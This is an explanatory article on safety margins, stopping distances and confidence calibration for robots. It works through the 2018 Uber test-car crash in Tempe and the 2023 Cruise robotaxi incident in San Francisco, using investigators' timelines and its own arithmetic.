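# Safety margins and cautious control for robots whose confidence may be wrong

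## Why a robot cannot take back a movement

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Driverless cars, factory arms, warehouse trucks, drones and floor cleaners are all robots. They all act on estimates of where things are, what they are and how they will move next. The software gives many of these estimates a probability of being right, sometimes as an explicit number and sometimes only by acting as if there were no alternative. Engineers call this probability the system's confidence, and they call a system overconfident when its confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right.

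When an overconfident spelling checker inserts a wrong word, the writer can change it back, but a car that has misread the road is already moving toward whatever it misread. Engineers therefore add a safety margin of distance, time, speed or force so that an error does no harm. They also program conservative actions that stay safe when the robot's best estimate is wrong, such as slowing for a shape that is probably a shadow. Both measures can slow trips, cause needless stops or leave tasks unfinished. The size of the margin should depend on how far the robot travels before a correction can take effect, and on how closely its confidence matches how often it has been right.

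### From sensor to motor

Most robot software runs as a sequence of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver frames at fixed intervals. Perception software uses each frame to estimate what objects are present, where they are and how they are moving. A planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with its timing, and a controller converts it into commands for the motors, brakes and steering. Each step takes time, so the motors are always responding to an earlier scene.

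*COLA* (2023), a study of delay in driverless cars, splits reaction time into the wait for the next sensor frame, the running time of the computing modules, and any stall while the computer finishes earlier work. The frame rate limits the wait. If a lidar produces ten frames a second, a car that cuts in just after one frame can go unrecorded for a tenth of a second. Delays inside the computer are often larger. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured a full-size driverless vehicle that took an average of 522 milliseconds to get from perception to decision, including 369 milliseconds passing messages between programs. Letting the programs share memory instead cut the total to 290 milliseconds, which shortens an emergency stop at 64 km/h by 4.14 metres.

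That figure covers only the time up to the decision, and the wheels still have to respond. For a car under remote control, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates the steering delay at about 270 milliseconds. The researchers got this number by subtraction because they could not measure the steering stage directly. The camera and steering delays together made up nearly 400 of the 500 milliseconds between a driver's movement and its visible result.

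The neural network's share of the delay varies widely. The small vehicle in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) needed a median of 59.5 milliseconds from image to motor signal, of which the network took only 2.5. With large models, the network accounts for most of the delay. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed camera-based driving models on one type of graphics card and found median running times from 63 milliseconds to more than 4 seconds. When they gave a leading model a deadline shorter than its running time, it collided on 80 to 90% of routes in simulation. Its estimates were as good as before but arrived too late. Even a network that runs in 5 milliseconds can produce a useless command if its input has waited 100 milliseconds in a queue, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory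 points out in *Physical AI* (2026). Safety therefore depends on how old the observation is when the motor acts on it.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a robot moves at speed *v* when a hazard first becomes noticeable. During the delay *t* it carries on at the same speed and covers *v·t*. Then the brakes slow it at a constant rate *a*, and it comes to rest after *v/a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*/2 times *v/a*, or *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is the sum:

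*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the formula gives these values:

| Speed | Covered during the delay | Covered while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |

Half a second is a reasonable value for *t*, because He and Shi's vehicle took slightly longer than that before its brakes began to act. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s more than triples the stopping distance, because the braking term grows with the square of speed. The table can also be used to find a speed limit from a sensor's range. A robot that can sense only 30 metres ahead must travel at no more than 15 m/s to be able to stop for something that appears at the edge of that range.

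The braking rate is itself an estimate, and a robot can be overconfident about it. If a wet surface halves *a* to 2.5 m/s², the stop from 20 m/s takes 90 metres instead of 50, and a planner still using the dry-road value will leave 40 metres too little. A robot that cannot swerve is committed to the whole stopping distance and will travel it whatever its sensors detect next.

### Inevitable collision states

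A collision can become unavoidable well before the robot touches anything. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) named this condition and defined it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a large wall at 100 km/h. Decelerating at 5 m/s², it would need about 77 metres for braking alone. For a stationary robot, the inevitable collision states are only those inside the wall. As speed rises, the region extends in front of the wall by a distance that grows with the square of the speed.

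Moving obstacles enlarge the region further. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) calculates this for a robot on a straight line that meets an object coming the other way at speed *v_b*. Because the object would still hit a stopped robot, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it matches the object's speed, which requires a gap of (*v* + *v_b*)²/(2*a*). If both are moving at 10 m/s and the robot brakes and reverses at 5 m/s², the gap is 40 metres, against 10 metres for a stationary object, before any allowance for delay. Fraichard concluded from such cases that, for motion to be safe, the planner has to account for the robot's own dynamics, account for the future movement of other objects, and look ahead without a time limit, or at least until the robot reaches a safe goal.

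Working robots of the period failed these requirements. Several museum guide robots used methods that treated every walking visitor as a stationary object, yet they operated in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the visitors had avoided the robots. Nobody tested this, but it is a reason to be careful with clean safety records, because they may reflect the caution of the people nearby.

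Avoiding every inevitable collision state is difficult. LaValle notes that no practical method can accurately identify these states for robots in general, so planners usually check only for actual collisions. In dense crowds, nearly every state can also be an inevitable collision state. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a robot which avoids all such states has to stop and wait too often, and they proposed accepting a stated probability of collision instead. That approach depends on how good the probability estimate is. Fraichard's analysis assumes the robot has a complete model of its surroundings, including future movements. A real robot has only estimates, so it can enter an inevitable collision state while they show a clear path.

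### Which failures allow a second attempt

A program that fails on a computer can usually restart from a saved state, but outside a simulator, no command can return a robot and its surroundings to an earlier state. Momentum keeps the robot moving after its software has detected a mistake, and contact may break the robot or the thing it touches. Even a harmless failure can change the scene so that the robot's plan no longer fits it.

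Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, built a set of simulated tasks around this last problem. Because a simulator can save and restore its exact state, they could take any situation, search for a way back to the start, and label it recoverable or not. Their tasks cover five classes of irreversibility:

- Object-state: the robot pushes an object off the table, and it lands out of reach.
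- Structural: a joint exceeds its torque or speed limit, the motor burns out, and the arm loses part of its range for good.
- Relational: two arms working together drop an item into a gap that neither can reach.
- Material: a heap of loose grains spreads too far to gather up again.
- Semantic: the robot does things in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before it has put the contents in.

Predicting such a failure does not always help the robot prevent it. Changing the workspace can sometimes help when better prediction cannot. In one experiment, a simulated arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table while a learned monitor predicted falls. At the most severe hazard setting, the monitor scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cube still fell to the floor in about 95% of runs, whether or not the safety layer intervened, and a version with access to the simulator's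 true labels did no better. The arm could not reach around in front of a cube that was already sliding. In a related test with a plain shelf below the table edge, objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could retrieve every one.

Other failures allow another try. *HarnessPAI* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) lists repairs that its robot software reuses from task to task, such as locating an object again after a missed grasp and gripping again after a slip. In the same work, a robot arm knocked over a pot and could not continue. A robot can often repeat a missed grasp because the object stays where it was and nothing has broken. If the fingers had nudged the object toward the table edge, the second attempt would start from a worse position than the first.

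The Shanghai team therefore allows a retry only if enough resources remain, the risk is acceptable, and there is evidence that another attempt will deal with the cause. Its laboratory examples show that a retry can itself cause harm. If a robot dispenses a liquid and the confirmation message gets lost, repeating the command doubles the dose. Retrying also cannot fix a mixture that contains the wrong reagent, so the robot has to check the reagent before adding it.

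### Calibration

A check before the act is only as good as the confidence behind it. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual results. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*,

P(success | confidence *c*) = *c*

Here "success" means that the estimate or action turned out right, for example that the lane was clear or the grasp held. Of the estimates and actions to which the software gave a probability of 0.9, nine in ten should have succeeded. The same test applies to any robot that reports a confidence, including those running vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

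To measure the disagreement, an evaluator sorts past cases into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the cases. The result is the expected calibration error. An invented record of 1,000 judgements that a path was clear shows the arithmetic:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Path was clear | Actual rate | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
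|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The expected calibration error is 0.024 + 0.030 + 0.005 = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points. This number has weaknesses as a safety measure. It ignores direction, so the underconfidence in the bottom row counts the same as overconfidence would. It also makes the top row look like the best of the three, although an obstacle blocked the path there five times as often as the software predicted (5% of cases instead of 1%). A robot is least likely to slow down in those cases. Software can also have a low error without being informative. A program that output 0.875 every time, the overall success rate in this record, would have an error of zero but could not distinguish a clear path from a blocked one.

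Verifying that a risk is small also takes many trials. The Shanghai team gives the example of twenty trials without a failure, after which the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, showing that a risk is below 2% takes about 150 independent trials without a failure.

### Noise and ignorance

Such a record reflects two sources of error, which need different treatment. One is sensor noise, the scatter in repeated measurements of the same thing. For example, a lidar may measure the distance to a post as 29.9 metres, then 30.2, then 30.0. Engineers can measure this scatter in advance and reduce it by averaging. If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred readings cuts the scatter to a tenth.

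In *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) bound a robot's collision risk when the noise in its obstacle estimates is of a known kind. They enlarge each estimated obstacle into a region, called a shadow, that contains the real obstacle with at least a chosen probability. A path that stays outside the shadows then has a collision risk below a stated limit, which was 0.26% for one path in their demonstration. The proof holds only if the noise follows the assumed distribution and perception has not missed an obstacle.

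The other source is ignorance. A classifier whose training images contained no fallen trees may label one as a patch of shade with the same high confidence in every frame, in which case averaging a hundred frames would not correct the mistake. Engineers call the underlying cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or calibrated and those it meets in use. A calibration record from familiar roads gives no assurance on unfamiliar ones, because it lacks the cases that would have lowered the success rate.

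More data from the new conditions can repair some of this. Huang and colleagues distinguish these distribution gaps from sensing gaps, where the sensors never captured the information, and show that retraining on the same sensors cannot close a sensing gap. When they moderately cropped a camera's images, the car's position two seconds later fell outside the picture in 79.7% of the frames in which the car was turning. A planner with such a limited view needs a wider camera or a lower speed.

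### When stopping is worth it

Suppose a collision causes a loss of 1,000 units, stopping causes a certain loss of 20, and *p* is the probability that continuing leads to a collision. The expected loss from continuing is 1,000*p*, so the robot should continue only if *p* is below 2%. A miscalibrated robot that underestimates *p* may continue when it should stop.

If the software states a risk of 1%, the expected loss from proceeding appears to be 10, half the loss from stopping, so the robot proceeds. If the true risk is 5%, the expected loss is 50, two and a half times the loss from stopping. The top row of the calibration table covers 600 such cases. At the stated risk, proceeding every time would produce 6 collisions and a loss of 6,000. It actually produces 30 collisions and a loss of 30,000, while stopping every time would have produced a loss of 12,000. The error of four percentage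 points changes the decision because the threshold lies between the stated risk and the true one.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, which the example ignores. If halting in traffic carries a 1% collision risk, the threshold for going on rises from 2% to 3%. The car also has to compare stopping with going on while it can still stop in time. With the delay and brakes assumed earlier, a car at 20 m/s can stop within 50 metres. If the hazard becomes noticeable only at 40 metres, the car travels 10 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 30, and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The stop that the example counted as a loss of 20 units is then no longer possible, however accurate the risk estimate has become.

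A margin provides protection before that point. The most familiar margin is distance. The planner stays further from an obstacle than the best estimate requires, and conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to size an error bound, can help set the extra distance. A margin can also be time, as when a car keeps two seconds behind the one in front. Lower speed shortens both parts of the stopping distance. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s reduces it from 50 metres to 30, but the trip takes a third longer. Where contact will sometimes happen, limiting force keeps it too weak to injure, but also leaves an arm with less strength for its work. Finally, the operator can restrict the machine to approved roads, speeds, weather and times, which for a driverless car make up its operational design domain. Extra distance from known obstacles does not protect against an object that the perception system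 misses. Keeping the car away from places where such objects are likely does help, but it rules out trips that need to go there.

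## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with an automated driving system. Such a system consists of the hardware and software that drives a car without a human at the controls. Uber's was still in development, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

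The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was 107 metres away on a dry road with street lighting. The SUV was travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 m/s. The car in the earlier example could stop from that speed in 50 metres. The system reported no sensor faults, and the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

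### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that label, such as continuing along the lane, and from the object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Herzberg was crossing from the left side of the road to the right throughout. The NTSB log runs as follows:

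| Seconds before impact | SUV speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
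| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way |

The label "pedestrian" never appears. The SUV slowed slightly near the end because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

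Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and handled Herzberg as a new object. A single position gives no velocity, so after almost every change the software predicted that she was standing still. The label "other" made this worse because the software assigned no goal to unknown objects. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the SUV's path.

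A correct label might not have been enough either. The software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from their observed movement, and only after it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and its training course included them.

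The software also made wrong predictions when it had kept some of the object's history. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of positions showing Herzberg moving sideways. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, apparently because it gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles in a lane than to the movement it had measured.

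Uber's software could generate several possible trajectories for an object, but the log shows only one definite prediction at a time for Herzberg, and the planner set the car's steering and speed by the current one. The NTSB's account of the design describes nothing that told the planner when a label was new or had changed several times in the past few seconds. The system never reported a confidence in these predictions, but it acted as if each were certain. Repeated label changes are good evidence that a classifier does not recognise an object, and this software deleted that evidence with every change.

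The software classified Herzberg as an unknown, motionless object partly in the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. Three tenths of a second later she was fully in the SUV's path, and that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

### The one-second hold on braking

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left.

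When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, Uber used the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

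Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) collected early reporting on the same concern. Two anonymous sources at Uber had told The Information, a technology news site, that the company had tuned its braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Timothy Lee of Ars Technica explained that cautious software brakes needlessly more often and makes the ride less comfortable. Lee also reported that Uber was hurrying to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year.

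If the hazard was still there after one second, the software checked whether braking within its two limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the hold alone would have achieved little, because by 1.2 seconds before impact the car could no longer avoid the collision within the limits. The software would have gone straight to the gradual slowdown.

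### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have done

The speeds in the log are enough to estimate the effect of each rule. The results below are simple arithmetic from those speeds, not findings of the NTSB. At 1.2 seconds the SUV was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and it covered about 22 metres before it hit Herzberg. The braking term of the stopping-distance formula, rearranged, gives the speed left after braking at a rate *a* over a distance *d*:

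*v*(impact) = √(*v*² − 2*ad*)

With *a* = 7 m/s² and *d* = 22 m, this is √(373 − 308), or about 8 m/s. When the braking builds up gradually, the speed must be calculated over time instead. The table does not account for any delay in the brakes or the slight slowing for the turn.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit | 35 mph |
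| Building up at 20 m/s³ to a maximum of 7 m/s² | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the SUV's measured capacity on that road | Stops after 21 metres, about a metre short |

The energy of a collision grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 18 mph has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than the limit on braking force, and it alone accounts for the difference between 18 and 35 mph. The last row is too favourable, because a brake delay of a tenth of a second would use up the remaining metre.

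By the same arithmetic, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph within Uber's two limits. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision, and after that it could not stop in time without exceeding those limits. At that moment the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the left lane, and it took another second to register an emergency.

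### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

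Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. The SUV avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, braking delayed the SUV long enough for her to walk out of its way, so braking can prevent a crash even when it does not stop the car.

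Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Most of its advantage came from braking immediately and hard. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, even though the road was dark and the difficulty was recognising Herzberg. Volvo also had an interest in the result. Its system was specified to avoid or soften pedestrian collisions only up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed for most of the approach.

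Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In European tests, a Volvo saloon with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

### The operator

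With Volvo's system off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

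The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road. In a visibility test at the site, a police officer in the driver's seat could see a person at the roadside from 194 metres away. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. They listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine.

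Uber had come to depend more on the operator's attention but did little to maintain it. In autumn 2017 it went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make over eleven months caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. Its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. People monitor machines poorly, especially when the machine seldom fails, an effect that psychologists call automation complacency. A safety plan that depends on a human noticing a rare error in the last few seconds therefore gets weaker as the software improves.

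### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase from 5 to 20 m/s³. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on. Uber also put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

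Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking early enough to prevent the collision. This is weak evidence that the software would prevent other crashes, because Uber had revised it after studying this one. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

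### False alarms and late braking

Uber's fear of needless braking had some basis. In the 18 months before Tempe, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a needless stop. The evidence is clearer for Zoox, another developer of driverless cars. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions among 258 Zoox vehicles. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2025), triggers for the braking could include a motorcyclist coming up fast from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk.

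Heavy trucks have the same problem. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, sometimes stopping completely in the lane. A false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made one truck jackknife, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*.

Regulators also face this trade-off with ordinary cars. A US standard issued in 2024 requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph and to detect them in darkness, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' association, which is suing to block the standard, says it would make cars drive erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. In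 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. The Tempe crash happened in those conditions, which is another reason to treat Volvo's simulation as a best case.

A needless stop usually harms nobody, because the driver behind can stop too, while waiting during a real emergency will often injure someone. But false alarms can be far more common than real emergencies. Suppose that one needless hard stop in 1,000 injures someone, and that waiting causes an injury in half of all real emergencies. Waiting is then safer only if false alarms outnumber real emergencies by more than 500 to 1. An immature system might produce that many false alarms, and the NTSB accepted that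 briefly delaying a response can be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable.

The fear of false alarms cannot justify that rule, because by the time it applied, the software had already spent a second checking the hazard, and the hazard was still there. Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the one-second hold. But its cars were then driving at 25 mph or less, and it had made many other changes, so the result does not establish what would have happened at 45 mph.

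Uber's rules also left out a milder response than an emergency stop, which was to slow the car gently while the object's label was unstable. Suppose the SUV had begun braking at 2 m/s², less than a quarter of its capacity, 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away. By the 1.2-second mark it would have been travelling at 33 mph with 27 metres to go. It could then have stopped in about 20 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits, so this would not have counted as an emergency and the one-second hold would never have started. If the object had turned out to be harmless, the car would have lost about 12 mph for a few seconds. But software whose labels change often would slow the car like this many times on every trip.

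## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

The car in Tempe braked too late. Five years later, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then injured her further by driving on with her underneath.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing Market Street with nobody on board. A human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left hit a woman in the crosswalk and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

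Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings from both documents into one sequence and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and Koopman had only the redacted text.

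### Before the impact

The robotaxi had tracked the woman for 30 seconds before she stepped into the road. The main events after that were:

| Seconds before impact | Robotaxi speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| 5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| 4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic |
| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
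| 2.0 | 17.6 | The software loses track of her |
| 1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| 0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. Its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived, and she was. But the car had not limited its speed in case she did something else. As Koopman points out, she might have seen the Nissan coming and run back toward the sidewalk, across the robotaxi's path. California law also requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as needed to keep the pedestrian safe.

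By 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software compared each path with the robotaxi's own trajectory and found no conflict, but it did not check whether the Nissan might hit the woman. The only sign of caution was a small shift to the right within the lane, possibly in response to the woman. The car began to reduce this shift 0.3 seconds later.

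After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently, and the car even began to speed up again. It later braked because an unidentified object was in the road ahead. Cruise had sensibly programmed the car to treat such objects as possible people, but the brake command came too late to slow it by more than half a mile per hour.

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had only just landed in its lane. The calculation allows for the delay in the brakes. Dan Luu, a programmer who published notes on the investigation, points out that the actual command came 0.53 seconds later. By then the car had covered about 4.4 of the 6.5 metres that had separated them.

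Every system takes some time to respond, so the margin had to come from a lower speed. Rough arithmetic from the logged speeds suggests that if the robotaxi had stayed at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, and a little over two seconds from reaching her. Even with the same half-second delay, it could have stopped several metres short. Staying at that speed would have delayed its arrival at the far side of the crossing by about a second and a half.

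### Whether a human driver would have hit her

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that the car then needs 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. A human driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but only 2.9 seconds separated the two collisions.

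That sum is too pessimistic, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact than one that keeps its speed. Exponent's result for the robotaxi gives a better test. If braking 0.78 seconds before impact was early enough, a driver who saw the Nissan hit her had about 2.1 seconds to press the pedal. That is just inside Exponent's range, so a quick driver could have avoided her. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at a lower speed, and one who reacted only when she landed could not have slowed before hitting her.

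It is uncertain whether a human driver would have noticed the first collision. Exponent accepts that some would have braked, but lists reasons others might have missed it, including glare and the pillar beside the windscreen. A former industry executive consulted by Luu guessed that most drivers who noticed it would have stopped completely, while Luu guessed that they would have slowed down.

Koopman objects to comparing the robotaxi with a human driver. Exponent accepts the acceleration because the robot was confident that the lane would be clear, and then excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted faster. The objection seems right, because a computer isn't limited to human reaction times and a camera on the robotaxi had recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Cruise nevertheless wrote in its announcement of the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her". The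 collision was unavoidable only if we take as given the car's speed and its failure to react to the first collision.

They also disagree about whether the software could have kept track of her. Exponent says it lost her because its detections were inconsistent as she tumbled and the lidar could barely detect her at the end. Luu quotes messages in which Cruise employees dismissed as an "insane hypothetical" the idea that the car should anticipate another driver's hit-and-run. Koopman replies that the sensors were still recording her, and that if tracking fails just after a pedestrian has been hit a few feet away, the pedestrian must still be close by.

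The second part of that reply does not depend on better tracking. When software loses track of a person, it can keep her last position and expand it over time into a region where she might be. If it had assumed only that she could move as fast as the Nissan that hit her, this region would have reached the robotaxi's lane within about half a second of losing her, before she landed there. A car that applied this rule to everyone who walks behind a parked van would crawl through a city, but collisions in the next lane are rare enough that slowing down for each one would add very little delay.

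### How the software diagnosed a side collision

After a collision, Cruise's software selected whether to stay put or pull over based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. The software classified this one as a side collision, which it ranked as less serious, and selected the pull-over maneuver that Cruise called an outermost lane stop.

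The software correctly detected the contact but misjudged which side of the car had struck the pedestrian, because it inferred the side from her position just before impact. At that range, the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view. The sensors detected only one of her legs, which was bent up and out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

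The left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after the first contact. The car came to rest at 1.78 seconds and set off again at 1.83. Several pieces of information could have prevented or interrupted this second movement:

- **Her label.** The software had last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. Keeping the label would have changed nothing, because the collision system already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error was in her position.
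- **The wheels.** Running over her set off the anti-lock brakes. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that the collision system used this as evidence of where she was.
- **The map.** The car was already in the outermost lane, so even with the wrong diagnosis it had no need to move. The map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software went looking for a place to stop that it had already reached.
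- **The cameras.** Her feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked them, so they were never linked to the person it had lost.
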